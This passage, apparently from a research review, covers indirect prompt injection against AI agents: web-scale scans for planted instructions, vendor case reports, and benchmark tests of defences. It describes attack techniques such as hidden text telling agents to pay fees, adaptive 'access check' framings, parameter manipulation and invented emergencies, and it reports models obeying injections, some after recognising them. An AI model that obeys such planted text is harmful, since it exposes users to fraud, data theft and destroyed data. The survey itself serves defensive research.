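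Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams compromised AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Their targets ranged from a browser assistant to an agent's memory. In one demonstration, Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks. The assistant didn't check that the click was real, so another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the attack ran silently.

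The forged click in the Claude for Chrome attack is closer to agent data injection, in which an agent trusts a forged label. It is not an indirect prompt injection, because nobody planted text for the agent to read. News reports often group such flaws together, but this attack provides no evidence about how agents respond to wording.

### Searching the web for planted text

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

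The search found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Using automated grouping and manual inspection, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one affected page in 124,000. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across an affected page every three or four years, although attackers can make this more likely by getting their pages ranked higher in search results.

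Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections found in this scan. Another 17.6% were in material that other organisations had placed on a site, such as job postings. Only 1.8% were in comments and other contributions from ordinary users, so the planted review or comment that many experiments assume was rare.

Khodayari and colleagues added results from two services that search for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The number of injections can be a misleading measure of how many people are involved. One template, an instruction for an AI system to send its user to a particular site, accounts for 1,262 injections, all on a single host. Another accounts for 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts.

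Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Each monthly edition of the archive contains two to three billion pages, but Google did not publish how many injections it found.

Reports from security companies give less information about how common injections are. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases in March 2026 and gave percentages for the attackers' aims, but did not state how many pages it had examined or how many injections the percentages were based on. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten sites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases, and it also gives no total. Both reports include a site that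 tells agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, so adding their cases together would count at least one attack twice.

### Pranks, protests and fraud

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. An injection can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%. For each aim, the last column gives the share of injections that used urgency or authority, which the researchers counted together.

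| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Hosts | Used urgency or authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 | 5.9% |
| Restrict use of the site's content | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 | 10.5% |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 | 19.2% |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 | 64.0% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 | 19.6% |
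| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | 0% |

The most common template is a request for random numbers. It could be a joke or a protest against companies that collect web pages to train AI models. Khodayari and colleagues class it as disruption and have no separate category for pranks or fraud.

Google did not publish the share of each type either. It described harmless pranks, attempts to shape summaries, search manipulation, text meant to keep AI agents away, and two kinds of malicious injection (data theft and destruction). It found only a few attempts at data theft and considered the destructive commands unlikely to work. Most of these seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

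Unit 42's figures come closest to showing how much of the observed prompt injection is fraud. Irrelevant output, the category most like pranks, made up 28.6% of its cases. Manipulating search results to promote harmful sites made up 8.1%, and unauthorised payments 6.2%. Attempts to get harmful content past AI moderators, which include scam advertising, made up 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the chart. The higher figure is probably right, because it brings the chart's total to 99.5% instead of 95.5%.

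Fraud is a minority of what Unit 42 found, but these figures may not represent the web as a whole. Unit 42 classified 14.2% of its cases as attempts to destroy data, while only 157 injections (1.0%) in Khodayari and colleagues' collection tried to run harmful commands. The two teams used different sources and categories. Unit 42 also rates severity by the damage an injection would do if it worked, so a crude instruction for an AI system to delete its database counts as critical.

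Different people may classify the same kind of text as a prank or an attack. One blog in Sewani's list contains hidden text that claims copyright and asks AI systems to write a poem about corn instead of answering. Sewani calls this a denial-of-service attack, but under Google's categories it would probably be a prank or an attempt to deter agents. Another page in the list asks for a secret key and tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking competitions. Sewani treats this as theft, but it may be part of a puzzle.

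Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Check Point all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to present the threat as serious. That doesn't make the samples false, but there is more reason to be cautious about how the companies label them than about the texts. Google sells both security and AI agents, so it has reasons both to stress the threat and to play it down.

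### The reported increases

Google reported that injections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The category covers only data theft and destruction, so the increase doesn't measure other kinds of injection, such as search manipulation. Google thought the destructive commands in the category were mostly experiments or pranks.

Without counts, the size of the problem is unknown. A 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which is much less likely to be chance. Google also does not state whether it adjusted for differences in the pages each edition of the archive contained.

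Khodayari and colleagues searched an older web archive for 9,681 affected pages. They found copies from a year earlier for 8,620 of them, and 5,672 of those copies already contained an injection. If all the pages without an older copy were new and no site had removed an injection in the meantime, the number of affected pages would have grown by about 70% in a year. The true growth was probably smaller, because the method misses injections that sites removed before October 2025.

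Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports a fivefold rise in "longer malicious payloads" among the prompts the company observed between March and May 2026. By May, these were close to 1% of the total. The company treats their length as a sign that they came from web pages or other content, as indirect injections do. Users can also paste long malicious prompts directly into a chatbot, so the measure is only a rough proxy for indirect injections.

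A heading on the promotional page for the report, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, states that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold, but the text below it refers to longer malicious payloads. Neither increase shows that agents obeyed more injections.

### Urgent wording in the samples

None of these reports counts urgency separately. Khodayari and colleagues come closest. They found that 2,864 injections (18.6%) used "urgency or authority". They had a language model look for eight techniques in the templates, then checked the matches by hand, confirming 72 of the 86 templates the model flagged for this technique. The count would omit any urgent templates the model missed, and it does not separate deadlines from claims to be an administrator.

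The combined category was also concentrated on relatively few sites, appearing on 127 of the 2,042 hosts. Of the 2,864 injections, 1,684 had no clear purpose beyond replacing the agent's task. In this collection, urgency or authority was rare in the injections that would do the most damage, appearing in none of the 13 attempts to steal data and only four of the 157 harmful commands.

Khodayari and colleagues also print 21 examples. None gives a deadline, but some demand immediate action or stress importance. One tells an AI system to give a job candidate the top score immediately, and another warns that anyone who trains a model on the site will lose their intellectual property. The examples are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common such wording is.

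Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the techniques it saw for getting past a model's safeguards as social engineering, a category that includes urgency. The category is so broad that it also includes a plain command to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which contains neither a deadline nor a threat. The 85.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers use pressure.

Some individual samples contain urgent wording. In one of Unit 42's cases, hidden text on a page selling running shoes is presented as a critical system override and tells the agent to buy a pair immediately or fail a test. A scam advertisement for military glasses contains 24 hidden injections aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements, including a demand for immediate approval. One of Sewani's samples is presented as a high-priority security assessment and directs the agent to a site's administration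 page. All three combine urgency or importance with a claim of authority, as many of the laboratory attacks do.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes another sample, a fake software documentation page designed to appear in developers' searches. Hidden text tells a coding agent that it can fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key. The text presents this small purchase as the next step in a blocked task, which resembles the fake workflow steps in AgentBait more than a threat.

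### Testing the planted texts

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on web pages, and these rarely worked. They asked 13 models to summarise four versions of each page, and the models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for the two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4.

The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the HTML shows the model that the injected text was hidden from human readers. Errors also account for part of the lower rate. They occurred in 20.3% of the HTML runs, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and still complied.

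These rates are much lower than those in most of the experiments described earlier. The texts were mostly crude commands, and the models only had to write a summary. The study reports success by model and page format but not by wording, so it does not show whether the urgent or authoritative texts worked better.

Zscaler's test gave the models more power by using an agent that could browse and make payments. The company put the agent in a sandbox with no real money and sent it to the page with the fake licence fee. Four of 26 models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The agent had no spending limit, whereas a real agent might need the user's approval to spend $3. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model.

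A second site that Zscaler found impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A second source made the deception much less effective, as it did with the false bank account number described at the start.

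Zscaler calls these results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The sites were real, but the payments were simulated. The cryptocurrency wallet on the payment page had received larger amounts than the scam asked for, so Zscaler thinks the wallet's owner may have used it in earlier attacks. The company does not show that any agent outside its own test paid the fee.

### Confirmed harm

None of the web scans or company reports described here identifies a person or organisation that lost money or data because an agent followed planted instructions. Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent taking a real-world action, but does not name any agent that did so. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one in the glasses advertisement had worked against a deployed system.

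Later accounts can report attempted attacks as having caused harm. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's public incident database, states that the two campaigns Zscaler reported resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's own report does not show any. Anyone counting incidents from the database would therefore record a loss that the original evidence does not establish.

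To confirm harm, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read and what it did next, and some reason to think the text caused the action. A harmful action after a suspicious log entry is not enough, because in Shah's control runs some models ran dangerous commands even though nobody had planted anything in the logs.

Many victims would not have that record or know to look for it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the agent's final answer often hid a successful attack. Users who never see a strange payment or a forwarded file cannot report it, and a company that does notice an attack may prefer not to disclose it. The lack of confirmed cases in these reports is therefore weak evidence that such attacks have caused no harm.

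The scans also cover only part of what agents read. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private emails, support tickets or server logs. Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its task, partly because they searched for phrases that do so. An email like the one in EchoLeak, written as ordinary advice to an employee, would not be in these archives, and a phrase search could miss it even if it were.

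## Tests of defences that filter the text or train the model

Agents will continue to read text written by outsiders, so many defences try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text. Some mark, screen or rewrite tool results before the model sees them, and others change the model itself. Most of these defences reduce attack success on standard benchmarks, but sometimes they also greatly reduce the agent's usefulness. Hardly any tests compare urgent text with calm text.

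### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Researchers usually test a defence against attack texts that somebody has already published. Suppose attack text x succeeds against the defended agent with probability s(x). A benchmark with N fixed texts reports the average,

(s(x₁) + … + s(x_N)) / N,

but an attacker who can try many texts will settle on the one with the highest s(x), which may not be in the set. A detector that recognises the phrasing of the published texts can bring the average to zero and leave that maximum high.

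In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). They used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers allowed the attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power an attacker would need.

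In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that such attacks often need human help and are hard to reproduce. Their automated attacker has far fewer resources. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes reasons for their scores, and writes a new one. The only feedback it gets is the number of user tasks in which the attack succeeded, and it stops after six rounds.

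After six rounds of adaptation, more attacks got past several defences on GPT-4o-mini. The detector PIGuard stopped every copy of AgentDojo's standard message, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got past it. For DataFilter, a model that deletes suspicious passages, the share of attacks that got through rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. A longer search might have found better attacks, so these rates are minimums for a determined attacker.

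### Warnings and delimiters

The easiest defences to apply change only the prompt. Delimiters, also known as spotlighting, put markers around each tool result to show that it is data. A warning tells the model to ignore any instructions in those results. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested two such defences on agents that type commands into a terminal. They chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran five models. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 14.3% with a strong warning that put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and added a reminder after every tool result. It fell to 25.7% with delimiters that named the type of source, also with a reminder.

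The warning raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. The comparison is a little uneven because four of the five models ran the prompt defences on only seven of the ten tasks. GPT-4o-mini judged which attacks had succeeded, and in a check against human labels it missed 24 of 60 successes. That sample deliberately included many hard cases, but the true attack success rates are probably still somewhat higher than reported.

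Delimiters did much less on AgentDojo. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, found that delimiters lowered the standard message's success rate against gpt-oss-120b from 26.5% to 23.3%, and that repeating the user's request instead lowered it to 14.8%. Both methods slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed.

Neither delimiters nor sandwiching reliably stopped adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% against both defences when they searched for attacks that worked. One successful attack presented the harmful steps as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could carry out the user's request. Repeating the request, as sandwiching does, helps little against this attack because the agent follows the attacker's instructions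 in order to fulfil the request.

A blocking step like this is a form of urgency framing, so the example is some evidence of how these defences perform under pressure, but it does not show that the pressure was the reason the attack worked. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked against the prompt defences and those that worked without them.

### Detectors

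A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads each tool result and blocks it if it seems to contain an injection. Russinovich compared three detectors with the prompt defences on 180 AgentDojo cases, using the model gpt-oss-20b.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| User's request repeated | 31.6% | 88.2% |
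| Reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% | 100% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% |

The two strictest detectors stopped nearly every attack, but they blocked so much harmless text that the agent completed only about half as much ordinary work. Prompt Guard 2 did not reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack, but during an attack it deleted the whole poisoned message, including data that the user's task needed. As a result, the agent completed about 31% of its tasks, compared with 55% with no defence. Prompt Guard 2 gave almost no protection against the AutoDojo attacker.

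In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, general safety filters did worse than the prompt defences. About 44% of the attacks still worked against Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which screen chatbot conversations for harmful content.

Detectors look for text that reads like an instruction, so they missed the false diagnoses in logs and the forged records described earlier. Ma and colleagues showed that this weakness depends on what the user asks for. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of their adapted attacks got past PIGuard when the user's request specified every detail, compared with 54.2% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the items on a to-do list. In tasks like the to-do list, the attacker can write an ordinary-looking item that doesn't read like a command to the model.

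### Passing on only what the task needs

An agent that needs one email address may call a tool that returns a whole contact record, including a free-text comment where an attacker can write. Yu and colleagues built a defence that withholds the rest of the record from the agent. Before a tool call, the model specifies the expected data, their format and which values would make sense. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fit that specification.

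This fails when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email to summarise. A further check therefore gives the passage to the model and tests whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that prompted the call. The table shows results on AgentDojo with both steps, against the benchmark's standard message.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended | Utility without attack: undefended | Utility without attack: defended |
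|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% | 0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The defence gives nearly complete protection, but with it Qwen3-32B completed only 44 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 81. Yu and colleagues found that the model often misclassified normal data as text that would trigger a tool, and removed information it needed. The defence also adds several model calls to each use of a tool.

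The test used three attacks, all explicit commands and none adapted to the defence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence would let through a false value in a field the agent needs, such as an attacker's address listed as a doctor's. An invented deadline could get through in the same way, because a time has a valid format and an agent that schedules work has a good reason to ask for one.

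### Rewriting tool results in neutral language

If urgent or commanding wording sways the model, a natural remedy is to rewrite every tool result in a flat tone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly. The agent's own model rewrote the prose in each tool result as neutral, factual information and left code, file paths, structured data and numbers unchanged.

Average attack success fell by 16.3 points, from 58.2% to about 42%, which is half the reduction that delimiters gave. It rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B, but each of those models had at most 140 rewritten cases, so these increases could be due to chance. For the other three models, attack success must have fallen by about 30 points on average, so the defence can help but is unreliable.

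Rewriting may not have helped more because many of the attacks asked for a specific change to a file, and a rewriter that preserves paths and code will keep those details. The rewriter may also turn a planted demand into a calm statement that a release requires a certain step, which looks like documentation. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary urgency, so their test shows how neutral rewriting affects injections in general. None of the other defence studies described here tests neutral rewriting on urgent messages.

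Rewriting could help an attacker who uses urgency. In the phishing experiments by Tan and colleagues, agents caught more of the emails that combined urgency with authority than of those that sounded like ordinary work. A rewriter would remove the tone that helped agents catch the urgent emails but leave the request in place.

He et al. use a more careful rewrite as one step in checking what caused a tool call. Their prompt instructs the rewriter to turn commands into descriptions, replace "you" with "the reader", delete any claim about who sent a message to the AI system, and leave names, numbers, dates and identifiers unchanged. The rewriter would therefore delete a message's claim to come from the system's administrator but keep a 16:00 deadline, stated as a description. Removing dates would make the tool results useless for many tasks.

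Paraphrasing without asking for neutrality is an older idea. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) studies it among other defences, using a prompt that only asks a model to paraphrase the text.

### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to give more weight to instructions from more trusted sources, a method they called the instruction hierarchy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says that this reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it, and that the original tests mostly used models answering single prompts rather than deployed agents.

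Later methods train models specifically on injections. StruQ puts instructions and data in separately marked sections and trains the model to obey only the instruction section. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore an injected instruction over answers that follow it. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta's versions of SecAlign with the Llama models they were built on, across 400 combinations of attack and task. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

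Russinovich trained a SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b, which cut successful attacks on the 180 AgentDojo cases from 62 to 9 and kept about 90% of the original utility. It also did well against parameter manipulation, in which the attacker changes one detail of an action the user wanted, such as the account that receives a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of this attack on each of 18 examples. Against the undefended model, at least one wording worked in every example, but against SecAlign, this happened in only one example. SecAlign's training data included similar wordings, so this was an easier test for it than for the other defences.

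Training must be repeated for each new model and requires access to its weights. It also does not make a model immune. Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke twelve defences, including StruQ and Meta's SecAlign. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tests defences against fixed attacks and then adaptive ones. It also fine-tunes Gemini on attacks and combines this training with other defences.

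These methods teach a model whose instructions to follow, but not which factual claims to believe, and a text can state a false deadline without giving any instruction.

### CounterSteer

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, changes the model's hidden states while it reads. It uses the direction described earlier, which separates runs that followed an injection from runs that resisted it. At a few layers of the model, CounterSteer replaces the hidden state h of every token in a tool result with

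h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖,

where d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of hidden states along it, and α sets the strength. The rest of the formula keeps the length of h unchanged. CounterSteer makes this change to all tool results, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

| Model | AgentDojo attack success: undefended | AgentDojo attack success: defended | Utility, relative to no defence |
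|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The delay from steering was too small to measure, but the defender has to run an open model and fit a new direction for each model. Quality drops more when the model has to reason about the steered text. When test questions were placed inside that text, gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems as well as before, but its score fell by 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 15.2 on following detailed instructions.

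CounterSteer resisted adaptive attacks better than the prompt defences did. It cut the AutoDojo attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Even when Russinovich gave a gradient-based attacker CounterSteer's exact direction and strength, the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. Nobody has tested AutoDojo against CounterSteer for more than six rounds, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that it would succeed more often with more rounds.

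Parameter manipulation remains the main weakness. In the search over 24 wordings, at least one worked on 13 of the 18 examples, and the most successful were bland corrections to a detail. Russinovich traced this to the point at which the model decides, when it quotes the planted sentence in its own reasoning and then adopts the value. Changing the hidden states of the tool result therefore happens too early. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, the most successful attack added a line to a bill, which is false data rather than an instruction.

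To find the direction, Russinovich varied how much authority the injected text claimed, from none to an explicit claim to override earlier instructions, but did not vary time pressure. In parameter manipulation, CounterSteer cut the success of attacks that claimed authority by 65–79%, but that of bare instructions by only 34%. If urgent wording affects a model in the same way as a claim of authority, CounterSteer should weaken that effect too, but this is untested.

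Even without a defence, claiming more authority did not always help the attacker. The success rate rose with the level of authority claimed on gpt-oss-20b, but on Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air it peaked at firm wording and then fell. On Gemma, the explicit claim to override earlier instructions failed in all 72 attempts at parameter manipulation. A defence fitted to one model's response to pressure may therefore work poorly on another model.

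### LaSM and pop-ups

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of changing a model's internals to agents that work from screenshots. They found that patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input, differed between right and wrong responses to a pop-up. LaSM multiplies the weights in a band of layers by a number slightly above one. The best setting for Qwen2-VL-7B was a multiplier of 1.1 in layers 7 to 18 of 28. A multiplier of 1.3 removed most of the benefit, and 1.4 made the model's answers incoherent or irrelevant.

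The test used 2,400 screenshots, made by adding twelve styles of pop-up to 200 images. Half of the pop-ups told the agent to ignore its instructions and click, and half contained an offer related to the user's request. The agent passed only if it closed the pop-up. Yan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to reason about the pop-up before acting.

| Model and type of pop-up | No defence | LaSM | Reasoning prompt | Both |
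|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, command | 18.9% | 66.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, related offer | 14.8% | 68.3% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B, command | 68.6% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B, related offer | 60.8% | 78.0% | 75.2% | 90.3% |

LaSM helped both models, but the prompt alone did better in three of the four rows. However, every screenshot contained a pop-up, and the prompt told the model to close anything without useful information, so a model that always clicked the close button would have scored 100%.

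A more realistic test used 224 phone tasks that another agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, could complete perfectly when nothing interrupted it. With one pop-up added, it completed 42. It completed 55 with a simple safety warning, 68 with LaSM and 59 with both, so more than two thirds of the tasks failed even with the best defence. LaSM's gain over no defence is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the warning could be.

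None of the pop-ups used a countdown or a threatened loss. Yan and colleagues say that LaSM does not distinguish harmful pop-ups from legitimate ones. If it works by drawing the agent towards the close button, it might lead an agent to dismiss a real warning that a payment is about to fail, which the main test would count as a success.

### An emergency without a command

An outsider could invent the deadline in the earlier alert that the orders database will stop taking orders in ten minutes. The alert contains no command, so a warning not to follow instructions in tool results would not apply to it, a detector that looks for instructions would find none, and a model trained to rank instructions by source would have none to rank. A parser would keep the deadline because an agent repairing the shop needs it, and a neutral rewrite would keep the number.

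A filter that removes a planted command can leave in place the false emergency meant to justify it. Suppose an attacker plants text saying that the disk will be full in ten minutes and that the agent should erase the backups. If the filter deletes only the instruction to erase the backups, the agent still believes it has ten minutes to free some disk space, and may decide to erase them itself. AIOpsShield avoids this by removing everything an outsider could have written, including any genuine evidence.

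Studies of defences rarely test the wording of the attack as a separate variable. Rashidi reviewed six, including those of StruQ and AttriGuard, and found none that did. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight defences and concluded that those acting on text are efficient but give no robust guarantee against carefully altered attacks.

*Under the Influence* (2026) is the closest work on persuasion itself. It tested whether an adviser could sway six leading models during realistic tasks, and a malicious adviser could mislead all six. The models could often judge the adviser's intentions correctly when asked, but trusted the advice anyway. The study therefore tested a prompt that warned the models of the risk, and a program that made them estimate the adviser's intentions before acting. Both defences target misplaced trust and do not depend on detecting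 a command in the text. However, the adviser was a participant in the task, whereas an agent reading an alert may not know that anyone is trying to persuade it.

A defence against false emergencies also has to let real ones through. An agent that ignored every deadline would score perfectly on a test that contained only invented ones, but it would leave the shop offline when the disk really was filling up. Because the agent can't tell from the wording whether an alert is real, it needs a separate reading of the disk to find out.

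## Tests of defences that limit what the agent can do

Some defences limit what an agent can do when planted text fools the model. They may fix the agent's plan in advance, check what caused an action, or hold a dangerous action until a program or a person approves it. These defences don't have to recognise urgent wording, but they need a way to handle real emergencies, when blocking or delaying the agent can cause harm.

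### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two models. The first receives only trusted input, mainly the user's request, and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads any outside text. The second extracts values from the outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses these labels to allow or deny each tool call.

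Suppose a user asks an agent to send the sales report to the address in Dana's contact record, which outsiders can edit. The plan has four steps:

1. Fetch Dana's contact record.
2. Have the second model extract an email address from it.
3. Open the sales report.
4. Send the report to that address.

If an attacker adds a command to forward the user's files, it has no effect because the plan has no such step. If the attacker replaces Dana's address, the plan still runs, but the new address is labelled as coming from the contact record. The report's label lists only the company's staff as permitted readers. The attacker's address is not on that list, so the policy denies the final step.

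When the agent combines two values, it also combines their labels. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), users A, B and C may read x, and users B, C and D may read y. Only B and C may then read a value z derived from both:

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y) = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The set of permitted readers can shrink but never grow, so an agent that mixes many sources may end up with results it cannot send to anyone. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, the arrangement of agents and tools strongly affected how much usefulness the system lost, but no arrangement prevented the loss completely. They conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

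A fixed plan can still contain choices. For example, a repair agent's plan might say to free disk space if the disk is nearly full and to examine slow queries otherwise, so an attacker could choose the branch by forging the disk reading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons on a screen. The paper also shows that screen work is hard to plan in advance. The plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo, and the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

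Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions in outside text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of following external documentation, which a strict policy can prevent. An engineer's repair agent may need to follow such documentation.

### Checking what caused an action

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, lets the agent plan as it goes but tests each tool call before running it. It rewrites the earlier tool results in less commanding language, keeps the user's request and the agent's past actions unchanged, and has the same model choose its next action again. If the model proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the model no longer proposes the call, the commanding language probably prompted the original one, so AttriGuard blocks it and directs the agent back to the user's task. If the model chooses the same tool but changes the details,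 another model judges whether the call still serves the user's request.

The replay approximates a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect of the tool results on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Here p(c) is the probability of the call given the original results, and p₀(c) is its probability when the results can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. Commercial models do not usually provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

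The agent continues to work from the original text, so a clumsy rewrite does not corrupt its data. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text instead, utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

The strictest rewriting level also weakens stated reasons. For example, it changes a message that a payment is required to complete the task into a report of a claim that the payment is relevant. This targets the blocking step, a form of urgency framing that presents an action as necessary to finish the task. The tests do not show whether this change helps, because the level below had already reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero.

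Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use replays to clean the tool result so that the agent can continue. After each result, they replace the user's request with a fixed question asking whether the content tries to control the agent and, if so, which passages do it. AgentSentry deletes those passages, restores the user's request and replays the decision. For a planned action a, the main score is

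S(a) = p(a | request, original result) − p(a | request, cleaned result).

When each version is run once, the score is 1 if the agent no longer takes the action after the text is cleaned and 0 if it still does. AgentSentry also compares scores over three consecutive tool results to catch attacks that take effect gradually. On 560 office tasks containing attacks, agents finished the user's work 92.3% of the time when they continued from the cleaned text, compared with 55.4% when the defence stopped them.

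AttriGuard did worse in tests by Zhang and colleagues than in tests by its developers, He and colleagues. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and AttriGuard interfered with 21–26% of harmless tasks. The developers had used other models and excluded 62 of 944 attack cases, mostly ones in which the user had let the outside text determine what the agent should do. Those exclusions may explain part of the difference.

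AttriGuard and AgentSentry both held up fairly well against adaptive attacks. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It beat AttriGuard in four cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six on Llama 3.3 70B, and it beat the other defences tested this way in 25–82% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found 19 modified attacks that worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17. The other two supplied a false recipient as a plausible fact. Longer tasks, with attacks that were delayed, hidden in memory or spread over several sources, were harder to defend. AgentSentry failed in 11 of 96 such cases and AttriGuard in 71.

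The two surviving attacks suggest that both defences may be weak against false emergencies. Both try to stop outside text from controlling the agent while preserving the facts it contains. An invented deadline is a factual claim, so the agent would probably see it in the replay too and propose the same hurried repair, which would pass the check.

### Keeping tool results out of the main context

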